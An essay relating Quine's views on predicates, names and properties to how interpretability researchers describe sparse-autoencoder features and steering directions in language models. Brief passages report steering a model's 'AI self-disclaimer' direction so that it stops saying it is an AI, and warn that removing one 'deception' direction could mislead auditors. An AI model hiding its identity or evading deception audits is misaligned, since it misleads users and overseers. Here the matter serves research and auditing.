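# Quine on Predicates and Properties, and How to Describe the Features Inside a Language Model

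## Names, predicates and the parts of a language model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model while it works. Papers in the field often contain sentences like "the model has a feature for French, and turning it up makes the model write French." *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result of this kind. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, the opening words "Artificial intelligence is important because". Without interference, the model continued in English, but when they turned up one feature at one layer, it continued with "c'est le futur" and stayed in French. Across four target languages (French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese), changing a single feature produced the intended language in up to 90% of cases.

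For such a sentence to be true, there must be a model and some text in French. It is less clear whether there must also be a thing called the French feature, or a further thing, Frenchness, that French texts share and the feature stands for. The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) spent much of his career on questions about what must exist for a sentence to be true. He held that "some dogs are white" can be true without there being any such thing as whiteness, as long as there are dogs and some of them are white. Whether sentences about features can likewise be true without features or properties existing depends partly on logic and partly on how language models work.

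### Names and predicates

A name such as "Socrates" is meant to pick out one thing. So is a longer phrase such as "the teacher of Plato", and logicians call both of them singular terms. A predicate, or general term, such as "round" can be true of each of any number of things (coins, plates, most wheels). Quine and his opponents disagreed about whether it also names something. In "the plate is round" the word stands in predicative position, which means that the speaker applies it to the plate. But English also lets a speaker turn the adjective into a noun and say "roundness is hard to achieve on a potter's wheel". The subject of that sentence is a singular term, so the sentence seems to be about a thing, roundness. People rarely notice taking this step, as when they go from the predicate in "this text is French" to the singular term "the French feature".

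Singular terms can fail to name anything, though. "Pegasus does not exist" is true, and its subject is a name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Commitment* uses this example to explain why names are a poor guide to what exists according to a theory. Logicians look instead at phrases of the form "there is an x such that ...", written ∃x. The letter x is a bound variable, which works like a pronoun and ranges over whatever the speaker takes to exist. "There is an x such that x is a dog and x is white" is true if at least one of those things is a white dog. Quine took a theory to be committed to whatever its bound variables have to range over for the theory to be true, so a theory that includes this sentence is committed to the existence of a dog.

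The research sentence contains a pronoun of this kind. It means roughly "there is an x such that x is a feature for French in the model, and turning x up makes the model write French". So there has to be something to turn up, and a follower of Quine can't deny that. This leaves open what sort of thing x is and whether the words "for French" introduce a second thing.

Someone who does want an entity to go with every predicate has two main candidates. One is a property (Quine's word is "attribute"), such as whiteness, an abstract thing that all white things share. The other is a class, such as the collection of all white things. Classes are abstract too, but they are easier to tell apart, because classes with the same members are the same class. People who believe in properties think that different properties can belong to exactly the same things. For example, nothing is a centaur and nothing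 is a unicorn, so the two predicates are coextensive (true of exactly the same things, in this case none) and share a single class, the empty one. Yet being a centaur and being a unicorn seem to be different properties. Similarly, two components of a language model might be active on exactly the same texts, and we could not tell from a complete list of those texts whether two properties are involved or one.

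### Activations and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and passes it through a stack of layers. It computes a list of numbers, which researchers call the activation, at every layer for every token position. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers and each list has 3,584 numbers, so a passage of 50 tokens produces 2,100 lists. Each layer adds its own output to the list from the layer below. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the activation at a given layer as the starting list for the token plus everything the layers so far have added. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for each possible next token.

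None of these numbers has a predefined meaning. A single unit of a network often responds to several concepts that look unrelated to a human, so researchers, who once hoped to interpret units one at a time, now mostly work with directions. A direction is another list of numbers, as long as the activation, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number.

We measure an activation along a direction by taking their dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, with (2, 1, 0) for the activation and (0.6, 0.8, 0) for the direction, an arrow of length 1. The dot product is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 2, which is how far the activation extends along the arrow. Taking this measurement doesn't change the activation, but adding or subtracting copies of the direction does. Adding three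 copies gives (3.8, 3.4, 0), whose dot product with the direction is 5. Subtracting two copies from the original activation gives (0.8, −0.6, 0), whose dot product with the direction is 0.

Much of the field assumes that a concept corresponds to a fixed direction, so that the dot product roughly measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Known exceptions include concepts that models seem to spread over several interacting dimensions.

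### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate directions without anyone deciding beforehand what to look for. It is a second network that takes an activation from the language model and approximates it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Its first half computes a strength for every direction in the dictionary, and most of the strengths are zero. Its second half multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. In the standard version, training reduces both the gap between the rebuilt activation and the real one and the total of the strengths, which keeps the number of directions in the sum small. The dictionaries that Chou and colleagues used contain 16,384 directions for each layer.

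Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, gives an example chosen because it was unusually clean. Grindrod looked up how a small dictionary rebuilds the activation at the word "growing" in a sentence near the start of *Moby-Dick*, where the narrator speaks of "growing grim". Four directions made a detectable contribution. They were labelled as representing forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", verbs to do with the human body, and, with a question mark in the label, words that predict "me" or "myself".

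The labels are written after training, which makes no use of them. A person or another language model looks at the texts on which a direction is most active and writes a short description. Each dictionary entry has a reading side, which is the set of numbers the autoencoder uses to compute a strength, and a separate writing side, which is the direction it then adds to the sum. Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, use "feature" for the writing side. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, complain that other researchers apply the word sometimes to a component of the model and sometimes to a property of the input.

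### Reading and intervening

A claim about a feature can rest on two kinds of evidence, and Wong and colleagues collected both. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using sentences in English, Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese. At first they only read activations. For each language, they kept the directions that were active on every sample sentence, then discarded those equally active on strings of random tokens, since many directions respond to things like punctuation rather than to a particular language. Usually fewer than five remained. For every language except English, the strongest of these was active on that language and close to zero on the other four.

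They then removed, at each layer, the part of the activation that lay along the top two directions for a language, as in the last of the three sums above, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. It became much worse in that language and hardly changed in the others. English was again the exception. Removing its directions had almost no effect, possibly because the model mixes English with its general concepts.

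Reading shows when a direction is active, but not whether the model uses it, since a direction could track French perfectly and have no influence on the next word. Intervention does test for influence, but under somewhat artificial conditions. Grindrod notes that researchers usually have to push a feature beyond its normal range to get a noticeable result, and that pushing it hard enough often leaves the model producing nonsense or repeating one word.

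The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a direction in the small model Qwen3-1.7B that is labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because of the texts that activate it most. The unmodified model gave a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Adding the direction at the highest setting eliminated the disclaimers. Halfway to that setting, the model sometimes wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. The change was cleaner in a Gemma model, where turning down a similar direction replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we". In both cases the label described the texts fairly but was a poor guide to the effect of the intervention.

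### From label to name

"French text" is a predicate, and researchers can check whether it is true of the texts on which a direction is active. "The French feature" is worded as a name for one thing. If that thing exists, there should be exactly one of it, and researchers should be able to find it again elsewhere and remove it without leaving any of it behind.

The first problem is that there are fewer labels than features. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) examined 722 features that human experts had labelled in two small models and found only 235 different labels. The label "plural nouns" was shared by 101 features. Some repetition is unsurprising, because the collection pools two models and many layers, each with its own dictionary, and the average label is three words long. But a reader who meets "the plural-noun feature" in a paper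 still can't tell which of the 101 it is, and McCann recommends reading such phrases as "one of the features carrying this label".

Even in the same model, a named feature can be hard to find again. Barez and colleagues report that two sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half their features. Frequent and clear features tend to be stable, so a direction for French may well reappear, but a direction for something rare is less likely to.

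*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes several French features in Gemma 2 2B. Removing them together damaged the model's French more than one would expect from removing each separately, but had no such compounding effect on other languages. Someone who removed one of them and concluded that "the French feature" was gone would underestimate how much French was left. That mistake is harmless with French, but it could matter a lot with a label like "deception", because an auditor might conclude that a model can no longer deceive when researchers have removed only one of several directions that fit the label.

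Most researchers would probably agree with all this if asked. But *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, says it is "surprisingly easy" to subconsciously hold a view of features that one would be unlikely to defend if it were spelled out.

### Quine and neural networks

Quine died in 2000, before anyone had trained a sparse autoencoder on a language model, and no one seems to have applied his account of predicates to such networks since. The nearest attempt is *gavagai*, a small Python program on PyPI, which draws on a different part of his work. Quine imagined a linguist who hears the word "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, and argued that the evidence could never single out one correct translation. The program compares two dictionaries, counts how many ways of matching their directions fit equally well, and turns the count into a score between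 0 and 1. The plans for a later version include an "ontological commitment detector". Grindrod cites Quine too, but for his attack on the idea that some sentences are true purely by virtue of meaning, which bears on whether features could be the building blocks of word meanings.

The logic and the experiments therefore have good sources, but the link between them does not. Any step from Quine to features that appears without an author's name is an inference from the two literatures, with no published support.

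## Quine's argument that a predicate need not name anything

In *On What There Is*, Quine (1948) argues with an imaginary opponent called McX, who believes in more things than Quine does. They discuss Pegasus before redness because Quine's treatment of predicates depends on what he shows about names.

McX reasons that if Pegasus did not exist, the word "Pegasus" would be about nothing, and even "Pegasus does not exist" would be nonsense. He concludes that Pegasus must exist, perhaps as an idea in people's minds. Quine replies that someone who denies that Pegasus exists isn't denying that people have an idea of him. Nobody confuses the Parthenon with the idea of the Parthenon, since only the Parthenon can be seen. McX confuses Pegasus with the idea of Pegasus only because he is unwilling to admit that there is no such horse.

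Quine still has to explain how the sentence can be meaningful, and for that he borrows a method that Bertrand Russell devised for phrases like "the author of *Waverley*". Russell rewrote "the author of *Waverley* was a poet" as "something wrote *Waverley* and was a poet, and nothing else wrote *Waverley*". The new sentence has no phrase that looks like a name for the author, only the words "something" and "nothing", which work as bound variables. To deny that there is such an author is to claim that either nothing wrote *Waverley* or more than one thing did. That claim is false, because Walter Scott alone wrote it, but it is meaningful.

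"Pegasus" is a single word, so Quine first replaces it with a description, such as "the winged horse that Bellerophon captured". Some names may have no obvious description, and for those he suggests making up a verb. Pegasus is then the thing that "pegasizes", and "Pegasus does not exist" becomes "either nothing pegasizes or more than one thing does". This method works for any name, so Quine concludes that we could do without names and still say everything we now use them to say.

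### Red houses, roses and sunsets

McX could complain that Quine has got rid of Pegasus only by bringing in a property of pegasizing. That raises the question of whether there are properties at all, and McX thinks there obviously are. There are red houses, red roses and red sunsets, he argues, so these things have something in common, and that is all he means by redness.

Quine accepts that there are red houses, roses and sunsets, but denies that they have anything in common, "except as a popular and misleading manner of speaking". The word "red" is true of each of these houses, roses and sunsets, but there is no further thing that the word "redness" names. He treats the fact that they are all red as "ultimate and irreducible", and he thinks McX explains nothing extra by adding redness to the list of what exists. Saying that a house and a rose are both red because they both have redness explains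 little.

Quine argues that "red" can be meaningful without naming anything. The case of Pegasus has already shown that this is possible for a word. Even when a phrase does name something, its meaning is different from the thing it names. In an example Quine takes from the logician Gottlob Frege, "the Evening Star" and "the Morning Star" name the same planet, but someone had to observe the sky to find that out. If the two phrases had the same meaning, thinking about the words would have been enough.

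McX then grants that "red" names nothing, but points out that it has a meaning, and suggests that this meaning might be what he has been calling a property. Quine finds this remark unusually penetrating, and the only answer he can find is to deny that there are meanings. He can still call "red" meaningful, because he doesn't think a word needs to have some object, a meaning, in order to be meaningful. He thinks that when people talk about meanings, they want to know whether an expression is meaningful or whether two expressions mean the same, and he would like to explain both in terms of what people do when they use and hear the expressions.

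He admits that such an explanation is difficult to give, and he didn't have one in 1948. This is the hardest step in the argument to accept. A reader who believes in meanings can agree with everything Quine says about naming and still reject this step, but will then have to decide whether the meaning of "red" is a property. Whether or not the reader accepts the step, the fact that researchers understand the label "French text" and apply it correctly doesn't imply that the label names something, Frenchness.

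### White dogs and cross-fertile species

McX asks whether Quine could ever commit himself to the existence of anything. Quine answers that he does so whenever, and only when, he uses a bound variable. His slogan is "To be is, purely and simply, to be the value of a variable." People can therefore say that houses and sunsets are red without committing themselves to anything the two share, but they do make that commitment if they say, and mean literally, that there is something which red houses and sunsets have in common.

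Quine compares two sentences that look alike. "Some dogs are white" needs only a white dog to be true. But "some zoological species are cross-fertile" means "there is an x and there is a y such that x and y are different species, and x and y are cross-fertile". Here x and y have to range over species, which are abstract things, so anyone who accepts the sentence as it stands accepts that such things exist.

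Quine adds that the speaker can avoid the commitment to species by finding a paraphrase in which the variables no longer range over them. He doesn't provide one, and finding one is harder than it looks. "Some horses can breed with some donkeys" mentions only animals, but it contains more information than "Some species are cross-fertile", since a biologist might have good reason to think that some species are cross-fertile without knowing which. Joining such sentences with "or", one for every possible pair of species, would avoid this problem but require a complete list of species.

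The slogan concerns what exists according to a theory, which is a separate question from what exists. Someone who believes in centaurs is committed to their existence, even though there are none. To decide what there is, Quine recommends choosing an ontology the way scientists choose a theory, by looking for the simplest overall scheme that fits our experience.

The centaur example also shows that the criterion is hard to state exactly. In Quine's wording, a theory is committed to whatever its variables must be able to refer to if the theory is to be true. On one reading, a theory is committed to a kind of thing if every collection of existing things that would make the theory true includes at least one thing of that kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this reading goes wrong for false claims. No collection of existing things makes "there are centaurs" true, so none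 makes it true without including a unicorn. Someone who believes in centaurs would therefore be committed to unicorns too, and to every other kind of thing.

Pickel and Mantegani (2012), in *A Quinean Critique of Ostrich Nominalism*, avoid this by reading "must" as logical necessity, so that a theory is committed to centaurs if it logically entails that there are centaurs. This reading is safer in practice, because people often want to know what a claim commits its author to when they suspect the claim is false.

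### From "round" to "roundness"

The argument relies on the difference between a term that names something and a term that is true of things. Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, distinguishes them by their roles in a predication such as "Mama is big". The singular term, here "Mama", refers to an object, if there is one, and the sentence is true if the general term, "big", is true of that object. The distinction doesn't depend on how many objects a term applies to. "Natural satellite of the earth" is a general term although it is true only of the moon, and "Pegasus" is a singular term although it refers to nothing.

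The choice between noun, adjective and verb doesn't matter either. "Mama is a woman", "Mama is big" and "Mama sings" all have the same form, which Quine writes "Fa", with "a" for the singular term and "F" for the general one. But "round" takes the position of F, while "roundness" takes the position of a. Anyone who introduces "roundness" therefore needs predicates to apply to it, such as "is rare". They will probably also want the verb "has", as in "the plate has roundness", which relates two objects, the plate and roundness, whereas "the plate is round" involves only the plate.

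Quine suspects that people came to believe in properties partly because talk of properties saves effort. A speaker makes a long remark about President Eisenhower and then adds "the same holds for Churchill". A botanist says that two plants have the following attribute in common and gives the description once. Both speakers are only avoiding repetition, but it is easy to conclude that there is a thing Churchill shares with Eisenhower. Quine doesn't count such an origin as evidence against properties, since the theory of electrons would be none the worse if its originator had first thought of it in an absurd dream.

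He is much less patient with people who use words like "roundness" whenever it suits them and, when asked what they are talking about, say it is only a manner of speaking. He complains that this attitude "drops the distinction between irresponsible reification and its opposite", where reification means treating something as a thing. He thinks that if abstract words are too useful to give up, their usefulness is a reason to believe in abstract objects. Later in the book he says such philosophers "repudiate an ontology while enjoying its benefits". Some of them reply that properties exist, but in a different sense of "exist" from tables. Quine can't make sense of the difference. He says people who don't care what their words commit them to may ignore the matter, but they shouldn't deny the commitment.

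By this standard, we can call plates round and texts French without accepting that roundness or Frenchness exists, but someone who wants to say things about roundness has to either restate them or accept that there is such a thing. Quine shows that restating is easier for some sentences than for others. "Humility is a virtue" can be restated as "humble people are virtuous", which is a claim about each humble person. "Humility is rare" can't be restated this way, because no humble person is rare. It means that humble people make up a small part of people in general, and this seems to replace one abstract object, humility, with another, the class of humble people.

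Some nouns don't need to name objects. We do things for the sake of our children, but no one counts sakes, so we can treat "for the sake of" as a single preposition. We can do without miles almost as easily. Instead of saying that the length of Manhattan is 11 miles, Quine says that the length-in-miles of Manhattan is 11, which relates the island to a number and doesn't require miles to be objects.

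However, we can't restate an opponent's sentence ourselves and then hold them to our version. Quine thinks we have to ask what restatement they would accept, and if they refuse to give one, the argument is over. Similarly, a critic of an interpretability paper can propose a modest reading of "the French feature", but only the authors can say whether it covers everything they meant.

### Why Quine kept classes and numbers

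Numbers are abstract, but some talk of them is easy to avoid. To say that there are exactly two whooping cranes, we can say that there is an x and there is a y such that x and y are whooping cranes, x is not y, and every whooping crane is x or y. The variables range only over cranes and other ordinary things. The same method works for six cranes, but it doesn't work for "there are just as many husbands as wives". Quine points out that the obvious restatements of that sentence need a variable that ranges over numbers (there is a number n such that there are n husbands and n wives) or over relations that pair off husbands with wives.

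Classes are useful outside arithmetic too. Quine takes an example from Frege, who used classes to define "ancestor" in terms of "parent". Any class that contains Ann and the parents of each of its members must also contain her grandparents, her great-grandparents, and so on. Bob is Ann's ancestor if he belongs to every such class. (This definition makes Ann her own ancestor, which does no harm.) It follows by logic that the ancestors of Ann's ancestors are also her ancestors. Someone who doesn't believe in classes can still use the words "parent" and "ancestor", but has to accept that law as a separate fact or find a clumsier definition.

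Classes can also serve as numbers, relations and functions, so classical mathematics needs no other objects. Quine accepts classes because the sciences need mathematics. He does so reluctantly, since classes can lead to contradiction. Russell's example is the class of all classes that are not members of themselves, which is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Mathematicians avoid the contradiction by restricting which predicates have a corresponding class. There are several incompatible ways to do this, and Quine finds none of them clearly the best.

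We understand the predicate "is not a member of itself," and it is true of many things. The class of dogs, for example, is not a dog, so it is not a member of itself. But no class contains exactly the things the predicate is true of, so even someone who believes in classes can't assume that every meaningful predicate has a corresponding class.

Properties lead to the same contradiction, and Quine thinks they serve no useful purpose that classes can't. He rejects them for these reasons, and also because no one has given a clear rule for when two properties are the same.

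Quine had earlier gone further. In 1947 he and the philosopher Nelson Goodman opened a paper with a declaration rejecting all abstract entities, a position known as nominalism, and readers treated him as a nominalist for years afterward. In a footnote to *Word and Object*, he takes some of the blame and asks them to read the declaration as a statement of the rules for that one project, which was to see how much one could do without abstract objects. *Quine's Intuition* (2020) disputes this account and argues that even late in his career Quine was committed to accepting one plausible reading of the declaration. From 1948 on, Quine rejected universals (things such as redness that many objects share) but not abstract things in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nominalism in Metaphysics* notes that these two rejections are related but separable.

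### Strawson's objection

The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1961 that Quine had never properly explained the distinction between singular and general terms. According to Quine, the singular term in "Socrates is wise" is the one that refers to the object of which the other term is true. But McX could say the sentence is about two objects, Socrates and wisdom, and we can rule this out only if we already know which word is meant to refer. Quine also says that a singular term "purports" to refer to just one thing, but he calls this a picturesque way of talking about grammatical roles.

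Strawson argued that such explanations depend on other ideas that Quine doesn't acknowledge. We normally use a name like "Betty" to help hearers work out whom we are talking about, relying on something they already know. We don't normally use "is pretty" for that purpose. The two sorts of word also group things differently. An arm is part of Betty because of where it is in relation to the rest of her, but a nugget is gold regardless of where other gold is. On this view, the grammar reflects a difference between particular things and what they are cases of. McX would welcome this view, since "what they are cases of" sounds a lot like a property.

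In *On naming*, Leonardi and Napoli (1993) similarly object that Quine mixes grammatical tests with tests of meaning, and that ordinary sentences such as "man is rational" and "our body is mostly water" don't fit them. They also question verbs like "pegasizes". Suppose a verb "aristotelizes" is true only of Aristotle. If this is because it contains the name "Aristotle", then Quine hasn't got rid of the name. If the resemblance to the name is only in spelling, then nothing guarantees that the verb is true of Aristotle alone. This problem is serious for someone who wants a language without names, but less serious for the argument about "red", which requires only that a word can be meaningful without naming anything.

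*Word and Object* already contained the basis for a reply to Strawson. Quine says there that if the distinction between singular and general terms depended on predication alone, it would be "pretty empty". A word counts as a singular term because of a pattern of uses. We can refer back to what it names with "it", and we can ask whether that is the same thing as something else. In logical notation the test is simpler, because a word is a singular term if we can replace it with a bound variable.

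This seems a good enough answer for sentences in logical notation. It is weaker for English, where "something" can also take the place of a predicate, as in "she is something he is not, namely patient". It is harder to say whether that sentence commits anyone to properties, and the same question arises when people count features or say that two models share one. But Quine doesn't need the distinction to be sharp in English, because he applies his criterion to the sentence as restated in logical notation.

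### Armstrong and the ostrich

The best-known attack on Quine's position is that it doesn't explain how different things can all be of the same type. Devitt (2022), who took part in the dispute, recounts it in *Ostrich Nominalism*. In 1978 David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher who believed in universals, discussed five theories that try to explain sameness of type without universals. He then mentioned Quine's followers, who offer no explanation, as a possible sixth case. He called them ostrich nominalists, after the bird that supposedly buries its head in the sand.

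Devitt replied in 1980 that there was nothing to explain. If someone says that a rose and a house have the property of redness in common, he replaces this with "the rose and the house are both red". On his view, they are both red because the rose is red and the house is red. He leaves the question of why the rose is red to the scientists who study colour, and he thinks that philosophers have nothing to add to what those scientists find. Where "F" is a predicate of fundamental physics, even the scientists can only say that the thing just is F, and Devitt thinks that explanation has to stop somewhere and knows of no better place.

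Armstrong objected that sameness of type is a plain fact of common sense which every philosopher has to account for, and accused Quine of "refusing to answer a compulsory question". If there are no universals, he thought, then a thing is just a blob without structure. Devitt considers this a caricature, because Quine's followers agree that the rose really is red. David Lewis, though sympathetic to universals, sided with Devitt on the general question of what makes any predication true, writing that "the ostrich that will not look at it is a wise bird".

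Later critics have mostly put the demand differently, holding that every truth needs some entity whose existence makes it true. The rose can't be what makes "the rose is red" true, because the same rose might have been white, so something else must, and many would say it is redness. But the rose and redness could both exist while the rose was white and something else was red. Armstrong therefore posits a third sort of entity, a "state of affairs" consisting of the rose's being red. Devitt rejects the principle that every truth needs such an entity. In his view, the sentence is true because of how the rose is, and "how the rose is" doesn't name an extra thing.

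Pickel and Mantegani raise a different objection. Devitt had argued that his view is better because it is more economical, and they deny that it is more economical. They imagine a world consisting of a blue sphere, a green cube, an orange sphere and a blue cone. A follower of Quine has to say that this world contains six sorts of thing, namely blue things, green things, orange things, spheres, cubes and cones. A believer in universals needs only four sorts, which are particulars, universals, things that have universals and things that particulars have.

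The result depends on what we count. If we count individual things, the follower of Quine has four, while the believer in universals has the same four plus six universals. Devitt replies that he claimed only that universals add nothing to explanations. Both sides have merely described the box, and since nothing happens in it, there is nothing to explain. Still, Pickel and Mantegani are right that predicates matter to what a theory says there is. A theory with fewer objects in its ontology may need more unexplained predicates in its ideology, which is Quine's word for a theory's stock of predicates.

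In *Mirage Realism Revisited*, Tugby calls the exchange between Armstrong and Devitt inconclusive. Devitt seems to have the stronger argument on whether "the rose is red" commits anyone to the existence of redness, since Armstrong gets the commitment only by adding a principle that Quine's followers see no reason to accept. The exchange doesn't settle whether we need properties for other purposes, such as saying what caused what. If a direction in a language model is active on a thousand texts and all of them are French, a follower of Quine still has as much reason as anyone to ask how training produced a direction like that.

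### Three questions to ask about a sentence

Quine's advice to restate a sentence invites an old objection, which Devitt traces to a paper of 1958 by William Alston. If "the rose has the property of redness" and "the rose is red" come to the same thing, why should we trust the second about what exists rather than the first? Devitt answers that they don't have to mean the same. The first sentence really does commit a speaker to redness. The speaker gives it up for the second because the second will do everything they wanted, and in science too one drops a theory if a cheaper one explains as much. So a restatement can fail, and we find out by looking at what the speaker wanted the original sentence for. That suggests three questions:

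1. What do the variables in the sentence range over?
2. Can we restate it so that they no longer range over those things?
3. What do we lose if we do?

Suppose someone says that one painting has more colours than another. Taken at face value, this sentence quantifies over colours, and also over numbers if we compare by counting. We could instead say that the first painting is red in some places, blue in others and green in others, while the second is only red and blue. This restatement doesn't mention colours as things, but someone who counted the colours and has forgotten which they were couldn't give it, because it specifies each colour.

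Quine also suggests taking red to be all the red stuff in the world, a single physical object scattered over many places. The speaker can then still count colours without believing in properties. A colour that nothing has ever had would not be counted, but someone comparing two paintings has no need to count it.

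## What "feature" stands for, and how far a feature works like a predicate

A reader needs to know what the writer counts as a feature before working out what the variables in "the model has a feature for French" range over. This varies a good deal from paper to paper. Features are sometimes in the text that the model reads and sometimes in the model itself.

### Definitions

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study of how small networks store more features than they have dimensions. The paper considers three definitions of "feature" and finds a problem with each. If a feature is any function of the input, then cats plus cars counts as a third feature alongside cats and cars, though it looks more like a mixture of the two. If a feature is a property that humans can understand, then a chemical structure that only AlphaFold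 (a program that predicts how proteins fold) had discovered would not count until a chemist understood it too. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admitted that this definition is slightly circular and said they weren't overly attached to it.

On all three definitions, the feature belongs to the input, and the network represents it with a direction. The preferred definition also makes every claim about a feature depend on a network that may not exist. Someone who says that a small model represents the feature "plural noun" implies that a much larger model would set aside a neuron for plural nouns. Experiments on the small model provide no direct evidence of that.

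Quine would probably have preferred to define features as functions, because he could treat a function as a class of input-value pairs. Two functions are the same if they give the same value for every input, whereas there is no such rule for properties. But this definition counts far too many things as features to pick out anything of interest, which is roughly why Elhage and colleagues objected to it.

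Since 2022, "feature" has mostly referred to something inside the model. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list four things that interpretability researchers call features: a single neuron, a direction, an entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary (now the dominant use), and a component of a circuit, a set of connected parts that together produce some behaviour. They themselves use the word for any subspace, meaning a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional counterpart in the space of activations, and leave it to experiments to determine whether a given subspace means anything. By this definition every model has infinitely many features, nearly all of them meaningless. It is therefore trivially true that a model has a feature, and the substantive claim is that the feature is for something in particular, such as French.

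Barez and colleagues make a feature's meaning part of its definition. They define a feature associated with a concept as a geometric structure in activation space "whose activation is predictive of, and causally relevant to," the presence or expression of that concept. So a direction counts as a feature only if it passes both kinds of test, reading and intervention. They add that several structures may be associated with the same concept, so finding one that passes doesn't justify calling it "the" feature for that concept.

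Barez and colleagues' definition also mentions concepts, which they define as distinct, reusable units of information or knowledge that one can identify across different contexts. Taken literally, "there is a structure φ and a concept c such that φ is predictive of c" has two bound variables, so anyone who accepts it accepts concepts as well as structures. We seem able to avoid mentioning a concept in the case of French, by saying that the structure is predictive of whether the text is French. But Barez and colleagues deliberately allow for concepts that no human can name, and we can't paraphrase those away because we have no predicate to put in their place.

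### Vehicle and content

Williams and colleagues recommend a distinction that philosophers of mind use to clear up this kind of confusion. A representation's vehicle is the internal state or component that carries the information, and its content is what the information is about. In a printed book, the vehicle of the word "whale" is ink, and its content has to do with whales. The features in *Toy Models* are contents, while those on the list by Joshi and colleagues are vehicles. Barez and colleagues define a vehicle by its relation to a content.

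Between them, these authors use "feature" for at least four relevant kinds of thing. One is a property of the input, such as being in French. Such properties, if they exist, are abstract, and Quine refused to believe in them.

A direction is abstract too, but Quine could tolerate it because it is a list of numbers, and he accepted numbers for the sake of science. The numbers alone don't identify a part of a model, though. The same list would also be a direction at a different layer, or in another model with lists of that length, but it would probably correspond to nothing there. A writer who talks about a direction therefore needs to say which model and layer it belongs to.

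A dictionary entry belongs to the sparse autoencoder, not the language model, and researchers could delete the autoencoder without changing the language model. Finally, "feature" can stand for an event, in which a direction is active with a certain strength at one token position during one run. The event takes place on a particular chip at a particular time, so even someone who believes only in physical things can accept that it exists.

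These senses are easy to confuse because ordinary sentences about features mix them. Consider "the French feature is common in Canadian legal texts, fires most strongly in layer 20, and is missing from the smaller dictionary". Each part might be true of something, but no single thing could fit all three descriptions. The first describes a property of text, the second describes a direction, and the third can only describe a dictionary entry.

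Even after a writer has picked out a vehicle, its content may be hard to establish. A label rests on a correlation between a direction and certain texts, and Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use an argument from the philosopher Jerry Fodor to explain why correlation is not enough. Suppose a brain state occurs when a person sees a dog, and occasionally when the person sees a horse in bad light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and misrepresents the horse. But the state correlates better with "dog, or horse in bad light" than with "dog", so if correlation fixed the content, there would be no misrepresentation. Landau and Keren think that content also depends on what the state does for the system, including how later parts of the system use it.

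The same difficulty affects a direction labeled "French text" that is also active on some Catalan. Either it represents French and is sometimes active by mistake, or it represents something broader and the label is wrong. We can't determine which by listing more texts.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give an example in which the meaning of a program's output depends on its training. A bank has a program that predicts which borrowers will default. The programmers then retrain it to minimize the money that the bank loses, and it makes more wrong predictions about who will default. The program has become worse if its "yes" still means "this loan is safe from default", but not if its "yes" now means "this loan is safe from costly default". Cappelen and Dever conclude that we can't find out everything about what such a system's classifications mean by looking at its internal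 workings. This conclusion is uncomfortable for interpretability researchers, because they mostly study those internal workings, though interventions at least provide evidence about how the system uses a state.

### What directions share with predicates

A direction resembles a predicate in the respect that matters most to Quine. "Round" is true of many plates without having to name anything. Similarly, many activations have a component along a direction for French, and researchers can measure that component at any position in a text without supposing that the direction names Frenchness.

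Directions also combine, much as adjectives and nouns do. Quine says that a compound such as "red house" is true of just those things that both "red" and "house" are true of. Similarly, two of the directions active at "growing" in *Moby-Dick* were for forms of "grow" and for words ending in "-ing", and the word is both. Some English compounds don't work this way. A mere child is not something that is mere and a child, and an expectant mother may not be a mother yet. Combined directions also have exceptions, which come from the arithmetic.

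Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the five features' directions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon, with neighbours 72 degrees apart. If every direction has length 1, the dot product of two neighbours is the cosine of 72 degrees, about 0.31. So when one feature is present at strength 1, each of its neighbours gets a reading of about 0.31 even though it is absent.

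Pairs of active features cause worse errors. Suppose the directions are A, B, C, D and E, in order around the pentagon. If A and C are both active at strength 1, their sum points exactly along B with length 0.62. The activation is then identical to the one produced by B alone at strength 0.62, so the two cases can't be distinguished from it. Predicates never behave like this, since being red and round doesn't make a thing slightly wooden. The network can still work because features that are usually absent rarely occur together. Real models have thousands of dimensions, so most pairs of directions can be close to perpendicular, which makes the errors much smaller but doesn't eliminate them.

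Another difference is that activation comes in degrees. "The plate is round" is true or false (or perhaps borderline), whereas a dot product can be 0.4 or 11. A direction is more like Quine's "length-in-miles", which relates Manhattan to a number. It relates a position in a text to a number, so it is more like a scale of measurement than a predicate. We can always turn a scale into a predicate, such as "is active above 5", but we have to choose the threshold. A sparse autoencoder sets most strengths to exactly zero, so we could use "is active above zero", but which strengths are zero may depend on the autoencoder we use.

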